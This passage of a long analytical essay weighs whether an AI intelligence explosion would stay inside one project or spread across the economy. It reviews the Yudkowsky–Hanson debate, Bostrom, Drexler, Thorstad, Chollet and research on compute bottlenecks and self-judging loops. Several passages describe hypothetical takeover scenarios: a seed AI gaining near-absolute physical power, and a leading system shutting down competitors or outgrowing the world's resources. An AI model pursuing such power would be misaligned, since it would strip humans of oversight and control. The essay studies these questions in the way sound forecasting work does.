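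The main answer is that better learning methods would need less data. A law student becomes a competent lawyer after reading a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, so more efficient learning is clearly possible. Forethought cites an analysis in which the data efficiency of systems learning Atari video games doubled every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes roughly eight to fifteen years. If research went 25 times faster, and each doubling took no more work than the last, the same improvement would take four to seven months. It is generous to assume that doublings wouldn't get harder, and Atari games keep score automatically, while most legal work has no automatic score. Still, the calculation shows why someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 might not worry much about today's inefficient learning.

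Kokotajlo takes roughly this view. In AI Futures Project's account of the model, he names data efficiency and continual learning as the two limits of current AI that he finds especially plausible. He isn't sure AI has to overcome either one before it can automate AI research. A company could make up for inefficient learning by pooling what all its deployed agents learn, and for the lack of continual learning by updating the model often. He expects AI to overcome both limits soon after research accelerates. If he is wrong about the order, and AI research requires human-level learning from few examples, the loop would start later, but the systems that started it would already have what they needed to learn other fields.

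Reed's objection about missing data still applies to a system that gets no experience outside the data center. But human experts also learn from sparse, slow feedback. A diplomat may deal with only a handful of serious crises in a career, and an AI could surpass the diplomat by learning more from similar experience. It could also get that experience faster. A thousand copies that each spend a month working in a different organization would accumulate more than 80 years of work, and could share what they learn. They would need access to those organizations, and some lessons would still take years to learn, such as whether a policy worked over a decade.

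An intelligence explosion could therefore extend to the intellectual work of medicine well before it cured many diseases. A system might become better than any medical researcher at choosing which drugs to test, but the drugs would still have to go through trials.

Current systems give some reason for caution about ability too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes AI's very strong results on large software tasks to how easily the work can be checked. The AI can write a set of tests and then put great effort into improving its work against them. This method would not work for a contract or a peace treaty, because there is no good test for either. The same post estimates that AI can handle tasks two or three times longer on a standard test suite than on randomly chosen work inside AI companies, and this gap does not seem to be growing quickly.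 That is mildly encouraging for this view, but both kinds of task come from software.

### Whether AI research is a narrow skill

Coding is only part of AI research. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking, plan months of work, notice when a project is stuck and judge whether a surprising result is real. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine training an automated researcher on exercises that include managing a research team and predicting the outcome of an experiment. These skills would also be useful in biology or economics. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, perhaps because engineers and scientists plan and correct themselves in much the same way and differ mainly in what they know.

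Step 5 also requires some knowledge of the target field. To train a system in contract law, somebody has to choose suitable problems and recognize good answers. The automated researcher can leave this to human lawyers, which limits the loop to their speed, or it can learn enough law to do it itself. A learning method good enough to pick up law from books and a little practice would avoid much of this work.

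Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI may automate it only after automating ordinary work. If so, AI would already be general by the time it automated AI research, and nobody would find out whether a narrow system could have done it. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who discuss this objection, agree that the abilities are broad and would transfer. They still expect AI research to be automated early, because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, have plenty of data on it, and can do it entirely on computers. Coding has so far been one of the jobs most exposed to automation, which fits their prediction.

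But their reply makes the exception to the rule about narrow systems much smaller. The system they describe would probably grow out of a language model trained on texts about law, medicine and many other subjects, but with far more practice at AI research than at law or medicine. The argument is much more plausible for this kind of system than for one as narrow as a chess program. The system would already know other fields from books, but it would still need practice in them and ways to check its work.

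## One project or the whole economy: the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

An AI company that automated its own research might pull far ahead of its rivals, or the rivals might copy its methods and stay a few months behind. In the first case the explosion would be local because it would happen inside one company, even if that company's systems soon surpassed people at everything. The best-known argument about which would happen was in 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then hoped to build a self-improving AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts on it. "Foom" is their word for a very fast explosion inside one system.

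Hanson thought that the world economy, which then doubled about every 16 years, might start doubling every month or even every week sometime in the next century. But he doubted that one project could grow that fast while the rest of the economy stagnated.

### The seed AI

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky assumed by default that a single "seed" AI, designed for self-improvement, would become superintelligent within weeks or hours. It would then develop nanotechnology, which would let it build things molecule by molecule and give it nearly absolute physical power. He assumed this partly for safety, because a design that is safe in the worst case should be safe in milder ones, but he also thought it was the most likely outcome. For safety planning, he also assumed that the process could start in a system without general intelligence, so a narrow seed could still produce a general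 intelligence.

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that progress had accelerated in the past even though part of what drove it had stayed fixed. Cats, for example, do not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and people invented writing and science to help them think but still use much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no such fixed part, and it could use every gain to improve whatever had produced that gain. Yudkowsky expected such a system either to stall, because it was too weak to improve itself much, or to take off. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

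None of this shows that only one system would take off. To argue that, Yudkowsky relied heavily on how hard it would be for AIs to trade what they had learned and improvements to their code. Almost every AI project in 2008 had its own design. Even if two AIs ran the same code, he argued, they would form different concepts of an apple when they first saw one, and their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. An AI would find it easier to learn from raw data than to import what another AI had learned. Code improvements would be just as hard to trade, so they and any further improvements they led to would stay in the system that made them.

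He also argued that the system would have to be general. Human-level research in biology requires forming new hypotheses, planning far ahead and working with very abstract ideas, and a machine that could do this could learn many other jobs. He compared a machine that could do only one such job to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Chess was different, because a program can beat people at it using specialized methods that are nothing like human thought.

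In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set a much lower bar than Good had for starting the process. An AI as good at building AI as a sped-up team of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would be enough, and probably more than enough, even if it were bad at, for example, charming people. He even considered a programming AI with less general intelligence than a mouse. This fits a little awkwardly with the toaster example, since AI research seems to need hypotheses and planning as much as biology does. His answer is that a system might make up for poor ideas by trying an enormous number of them and using each success in the next search. A narrow system might then begin the loop without doing research anything like the way humans do.

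### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the speed of an explosion into a simple ratio:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people, including outside researchers whose published work helps every project. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system begins to supply most of the effort. After that, the system contributes more effort to its own improvement as it becomes more intelligent, and rival projects benefit from that effort only if the project shares its results or somebody steals them.

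A simplified case gives an idea of what this means for the leader. Suppose the effort is proportional to the system's ability and recalcitrance does not change. Ability then doubles at regular intervals. If a rival follows exactly the same path some time later, the leader's ability exceeds the rival's by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time)

If a rival is six months behind and ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as able. If ability doubles every month, the same six-month lag makes the leader 64 times as able. In Yudkowsky's example, the leader is only seven days ahead, but a final burst of progress puts it so far ahead that it can shut its competitors down.

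Bostrom therefore thought that a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project in front, since two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time. A takeoff lasting many years would give others time to catch up. But the formula above assumes that the leader's discoveries don't help the rival. If the rival can copy them, its recalcitrance falls, because using a known method takes much less work than finding it. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much copying happens.

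### Hanson's case for the whole economy

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to make other tools, and sometimes the tools in a set can be used to improve one another. UberTool plans to keep improving its tools this way, and to keep the improvements secret, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

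Hanson also used a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a self-improvement loop in which his team would use computers to build tools that helped it build better tools. He had seen very early what computers were good for, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

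Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because a mouse makes a programmer a bit faster but leaves the programmer's brain as it was. That is a fair reply about Engelbart, but it leaves open how many insights a better AI would take, and the two men disagreed widely about that. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add separately. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share common standards, the whole industry can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a long run of powerful insights about architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world.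 In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights might separate the AI of the time from superhuman AI, or perhaps only one or two important ones.

Hanson took the variety of designs as a sign that the field was young. New technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on one that later looks obvious. After that, competitors can use each other's improvements. He listed other conditions that keep a winner's lead small, such as leaks of information and firms that depend on each other's products. A lead grows larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but that farming and industry spread with much less inequality. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

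Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later and shorter version of Hanson's case. In the scenario Hanson describes, a small team finds a big innovation in AI architecture, which helps the team and its AI quickly find several more. The AI becomes better than the rest of the world put together at innovating, stealing, or some mixture of the two, and within days to months it controls more resources than everyone else. Hanson compares this to the plot of a super-villain comic book and gives 15 reasons to doubt it, each in only a few words. He argues, for example, that architecture has mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that people seem to have overtaken other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may not have needed a much better brain. When a reader complained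 that the cited studies were much weaker than Hanson's wording suggested, Muehlhauser agreed.

### How each answered the other

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Hanson's economic models treat AIs as cheaper people who can become more numerous but never smarter. He argued that ten thousand researchers working for a year can't do what a hundred could do in a century, because each discovery depends on the one before. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one person but can't do what a person does. A few weeks is also a much longer time for a computer than for a person, since an ordinary 2008 processor could carry out about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week.

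Hanson replied that a forecast about the whole world has to leave out most of the detail, and that economists had spent decades testing their simplifications while Yudkowsky's were new. He also tested against history Yudkowsky's idea that changes to the thing that does the improving matter most. If that were true, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did, but as far as anyone can tell, the three jumps were about the same size. Self-reinforcing loops are also common in economics. A larger population has more inventors, for instance, and cheaper transport creates larger markets. Together, such loops usually produce steady exponential growth.

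Hanson's examples are good evidence that one loop need not take over an economy, but weaker evidence about a loop that makes the inventors themselves more intelligent, since none of the examples did that. But the only such loop Yudkowsky could point to was human evolution, where the designer was natural selection.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking Hanson's kind of question himself. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, why isn't the most advanced country far ahead of all the others? His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import what other countries had already worked out. Our ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, and none of their useful mutations ever reached the chimpanzees. He then described two extremes, which differ mainly in how easily improvements spread:

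| | One project pulls away | The whole economy speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different for AIs to exchange knowledge or code | Similar enough to trade both |
| Research | The leading projects keep it secret | Developers earn more by selling it |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Where an AI's improvements come from | Mostly its own changes to itself | Mostly the work of others |
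| Projects that fall behind | The leader can shut them out | They catch up on cheap knowledge |

Yudkowsky still leaned toward the first column, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else in the table. As an illustration, he imagined a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. He didn't believe such a trick existed, but if it did, there would be only one winner, since no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. His view about where an intelligence explosion would happen therefore depends on his view about returns, and if each round of improvement gained less than he expected, the other rows would start to matter.

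Yudkowsky conceded that the second column was "not completely unthinkable". Hanson's argument had helped persuade him, as had the fact that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. He also thought that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it.

An intelligence explosion across the whole economy would not necessarily be gentler for people than a local one. AIs could trade improvements that can't be installed in a human brain, so all humans might fall behind the AIs at once. Hanson thought that people would keep their property, because the AIs would rely on the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Neither he nor Yudkowsky took "worldwide" to mean that everyone would share in the gains.

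### Many narrow services

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned Yudkowsky's assumption that a "self" does the improving, first in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and then in a long report the following year. He starts from how developers work, using one AI tool to generate training data, another to write code and another to test the results. As these tools improve, they take over more of AI research, and developers build each advance into a wider range of AI services. Eventually these include the service of developing new services. The process is recursive because AI tools help to produce better AI tools, but no system has to rewrite itself or even have a goal of improving.

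One AI service might write practice problems in contract law, a second might train a model on them, and a third might check the answers. None of the three could do most intellectual work alone. Together they would produce a service that drafts contracts, and a month later they might produce one that diagnoses patients. An intelligence explosion could therefore reach nearly every field without any single general AI.

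If a general AI has to be one agent, this refutes the claim that a general explosion needs one. If a collection of services also counts because it can do the same work, the claim survives. The broader definition seems more useful here, since the fields an explosion reaches depend on the range of work done, not the number of programs doing it. A thousand chess designers would still work only on chess, so the collection must include something that can start work in an unfamiliar field. Reed's objection about missing data applies here too.

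Hanson apparently pictured AI in a similar way. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he warned might be unfair, many AIs each have good common sense in the field they were built for, and only the whole group can do everything a person can. Yudkowsky's comparison with toasters was an objection to this picture, and it also applies to Drexler's services. A service that could do biology research might need so much general ability that it would no longer be narrow.

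Although people often group Drexler with Hanson, his argument also leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would happen within one project or across the whole economy. One company could own all the AI services and keep them to itself.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have more recently made an economic argument against the single-project view. They expect most of the value of AI to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from automating research. Research accounts for only part of past growth, and much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment. A company that automated only its own researchers would miss most of these gains. The argument is persuasive about where the money will come from but less informative about power, because a project far ahead at breaking into computers could do a great deal of damage before it visibly affected growth.

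### Whose predictions came true

Hanson was wrong to think that brain emulations, which are scanned human brains running as software, were slightly more likely than other AI to arrive first. He also thought well of Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts about the world by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that goes through the debate prediction by prediction, sides with Yudkowsky on both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly finds Hanson's position less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, and describes the researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano argues, without relying on emulations, that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it, so the world will already be changing when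 the better one arrives.

Hanson was right about sharing, however. AI designs converged, first on neural networks and then largely on one kind, the transformer. A better transformer can help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another system. They can even merge two models that share a design and training data by averaging the numbers inside them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each AI has its own private concept of an apple. But this shows only that improvements can spread easily when their owners let them. Secrecy was one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local explosion, and OpenAI did not publish the design of GPT-4.

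Computing power is a more complicated case. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person if somebody knew how to program it. An explosion might then start in a basement. Instead, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and the essay gives this point to Hanson too. It also suggests that by 2023 the companies with the most compute were limited more by algorithms and data, so Hanson's point doesn't mean that insights had stopped mattering. And if AI needs huge data centers, few projects can afford to compete, which is another condition in Yudkowsky's first column.

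Yudkowsky and Hanson could each find support in how AI learns. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without any human games and within days surpassed what players had learned over centuries. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge matters little compared with a good architecture. Hanson answered that he had always expected that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. Language models are much broader, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Yet one fairly simple design can handle many kinds of work. Yudkowsky later said that he had argued for something like this in the debate, but the essay found no clear statement of it there. Still, models this broad look more like Yudkowsky's economy that can make everything than like Hanson's collection of specialists.

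Another of Yudkowsky's forecasts has had less attention. He allowed that researchers might use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability before it could do much to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree, but it reasonably describes the years up to about 2025. He ruled out that researchers could keep pushing such a system smoothly past the level of the smartest people without ever setting off an explosion, and whether he was right about that has not been settled.

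Overall, the essay puts Hanson slightly ahead. A later reviewer was less impressed with both men, and noted that a prediction may not have been very good if people still argue about whether it came true.

### Whether leads are growing

No company has a clear lead among publicly available models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. That was roughly four months of progress, since the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. By November 17, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The two companies were probably close all along, since OpenAI did not make four months of progress in eight days, and the dates mostly reflect when each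 company decided to release a model. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind.

This seems to fit Hanson's view, but the index covers only released models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, their lead over everyone else is larger than the public scores suggest, and outsiders can't tell which of the two is ahead. Staff at the companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that kept its models internal and used them for its own research would keep its gains to itself, much as Yudkowsky imagined. But his scenario has one winner, and there would be at least two such projects.

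A close race today is also weak evidence about what would happen during an explosion. Ord remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a faster loop widens the gap between rivals who are only a few months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag is about five points. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be nearly 50 points, more than the whole field gained in the last three years. The index's scale is arbitrary, so it is hard to say what a gap that large would let the leader do.

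The four-month lag might shrink, because automated researchers could help a follower copy the leader's work as well as help the leader invent. A good enough system might reconstruct a rival's method from a published result or a few hints. But the follower would have to do this with the weaker AI, and within a few weeks for it to matter.

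## The view that the loop runs down

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about where an intelligence explosion would happen, but both thought that growth could become far faster than now. Others accept that AI will help to improve AI, but expect only a burst of faster progress before something slows it down again. If they are right, there will be no explosion, either in one field or in all of them.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a detailed case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Such growth is rare, so he wants strong evidence for it. For example, a famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026, but forecasters now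 expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

This is a good reason not to extrapolate growth to infinity, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite growth. A thousandfold rise in AI ability over two years would still be one, even if ability then leveled off. It is harder to predict how far growth would go before it slowed.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each further catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI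 systems doing research would run into it too.

However, harder problems stop an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the research effort. Moore's law went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold increase in research effort means that each doubling took roughly 15% more work than the last. In Forethought's toy model, progress slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last. An AI loop with the same diminishing returns as chip research would therefore speed up, if each doubling of efficiency doubled the supply of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an explosion, although the data are limited and the models simplified.

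Thorstad would question that proviso, because he thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which he finds hard to believe.

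But whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale, since a steady rise in chess rating is also an exponential rise in playing strength. Intelligence has no natural scale, and the argument for an explosion doesn't need one, because it depends on how much more research a better system can do. Thorstad is right, though, that people who talk about machines a thousand times more intelligent than us should explain what they mean, and why such machines would be so powerful.

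### Bottlenecks and limited resources

If nine tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Thorstad uses this point about algorithms to argue that a single bottleneck could hold back the whole loop. It also applies to a laboratory where AI does most of the tasks and people do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research such a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labor:

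maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

L is the research its human staff could do alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ, which lies between 0 and 1 here, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If σ is 0, the laboratory can do at most ten times as much research as before, because all its people can move to the remaining tenth of the work. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundred times. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, these limits rise to 100 and 10,000 times, and when it can do everything, they disappear. Human bottlenecks could therefore delay an explosion for a long time, but they could not prevent one after full automation.

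A bottleneck inside the software might last longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI keeps halving the compute that process uses, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25. The first halving cuts the total by 25% and the third by only 10%, and the total never falls below 50. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can only become twice as efficient.

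This is probably the most plausible way for progress to speed up and then slow down without an explosion. But the bottleneck disappears if AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

Researchers also get in each other's way more as their number grows. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and compute will bring increasing friction and repeated work. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Losses like these lower the gain from each round, but forecasts of an explosion already allow for some of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, assumed that making coding a hundred times faster would make research only five times faster.

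Finally, hardware has limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are strong reasons to doubt that hardware can improve quickly forever. They matter less to a software intelligence explosion, which uses the chips that already exist. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far current software is from them.

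### The evidence from Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing machines. Restating the argument in terms of design skill doesn't help much, because Turing's computers could not design anything.

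Bostrom's most explosive model assumes that a system gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He based this on the idea that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteenfold, and that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence. He is also unimpressed by Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, since humanity already has that library.

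These criticisms seem right about Moore's law and Turing, but Thorstad may have dismissed the library too quickly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while the newer recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Better reading material has mattered a lot, even if it hasn't produced a superintelligence by itself.

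Weak arguments for an explosion are not evidence that the loop will run down. Thorstad acknowledges that his reasons don't make an explosion physically impossible. His reasons put the burden of proof on those who expect one, and the best way to meet it now would be to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Chollet on culture and environment

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, doubted that a better brain would make as much difference as people suppose. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an accumulated culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human abilities, and people with very high IQs don't take over the world. He also argued that civilization as a whole designs AI,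 so a superhuman AI would be one more contributor.

In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science. Better science produces better tools for doing science, yet he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

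Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed out that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, but we can't infer from the limits of the smartest chimpanzee whether people can walk on the Moon. He argued that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. He thought an AI would need some experience of the world, but not necessarily much, and again cited AlphaGo Zero, which had needed only three days of training.

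Chollet also cited a theorem that no method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random selection of possible problems. One method can be much more general than another without working in every imaginable universe. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads 150 times and tails 75 times can sensibly use those flips to estimate the chance of heads at about two thirds. Estimating from past flips also works for coins with any other bias, so it is more general than always estimating 73%.

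That is a convincing answer to the theorem, but AlphaGo Zero is a better reply about local explosions than about global ones. Go's whole environment is a short set of rules that a computer can easily hold. Culture is also fairly easy to supply, since a language model reads a large part of what people have written, and every copy starts with what it learned. A company can't copy patients, courts or markets in the same way, so Chollet's point about the environment is stronger than his point about culture.

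Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been steady, which he blamed on bureaucracy. That explanation is less convincing, because ideas getting harder to find would produce the same pattern. But he was right that feedback doesn't always produce linear growth, as the long exponential growth of the world economy shows.

### More researchers on the same chips

The bottleneck in an AI company might be experiments. Researchers have to test a new training method to find out whether it works, and tests need chips. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, it might never properly test most of their ideas.

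Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can easily make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. The elasticity of substitution, again written σ, measures this and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of researchers and compute, which matter equally, and then adds only researchers. The table shows how much its total research effort would grow.

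| Researchers | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If researchers and chips are complements, even a thousand times as many researchers can only double the research effort, but if the two are substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the lack of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

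Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. If companies buy a lot more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, that suggests compute and labor are substitutes.

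The first specification uses total research compute and gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, because small experiments may not show what works at full scale. It gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

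The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-scale experiment became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu tried other samples and methods, the second estimate stayed close to zero or below it. The first usually stayed well above 1, but calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, a value too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements.

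The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. A different constant ratio would not affect the results, but they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

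If the second specification is right, a software intelligence explosion looks very unlikely. It would require new ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model that also rules out such an explosion, because algorithmic progress in the model depends on investment in compute. That dependence is an assumption, so the result isn't separate evidence.

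Some methods seem to need large experiments. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's algorithms seem to have saved compute, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that the most important of them work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such methods count against an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but thinks the effect is probably small, given how often AI companies are likely to measure their algorithmic progress.

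Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. Its past pace therefore doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving as fast if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The best reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. The best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio, called the compute multiplier, has doubled about every three months for leading models since December 2025.

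However, the models' final scores relative to the experts have not accelerated in this way, and have doubled only every 14.6 months. The models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result with few resources, but are improving more slowly at reaching a better result. The problems also had solutions that were easy to check and ran on a single chip, so the results are weak evidence about methods that only work in very large models.

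Weaker agents may be limited more by poor experiment design than by compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that giving OpenAI's Codex agent much more powerful chips did not improve its papers, because the agent designed its experiments badly. More capable agents that design experiments well could still run short of compute.

Some estimates fall between the two extremes, suggesting that a shortage of compute slows the loop considerably but does not necessarily stop it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times as much labor on the same chips would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. After accounting for growth in research compute, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas METR estimated 80%. Larsen and Dean (2026),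 in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of companies' compute would delay an explosion by about a year.

### Loops that judge their own work

A system that improves itself has to decide which changes to keep, and its mistakes can accumulate. Suppose that one in ten proposed changes makes the system better and the rest make it worse by a similar amount. If the system judges 90% of changes correctly, then out of 100 changes it will accept 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Half of the changes it keeps will be harmful, and it will make no progress on average. A system that judges 99% correctly would do much better, but if good changes became as rare as one in a hundred, half of the changes it kept would again be harmful. As good changes get rarer, the system has to judge them more accurately to keep improving.

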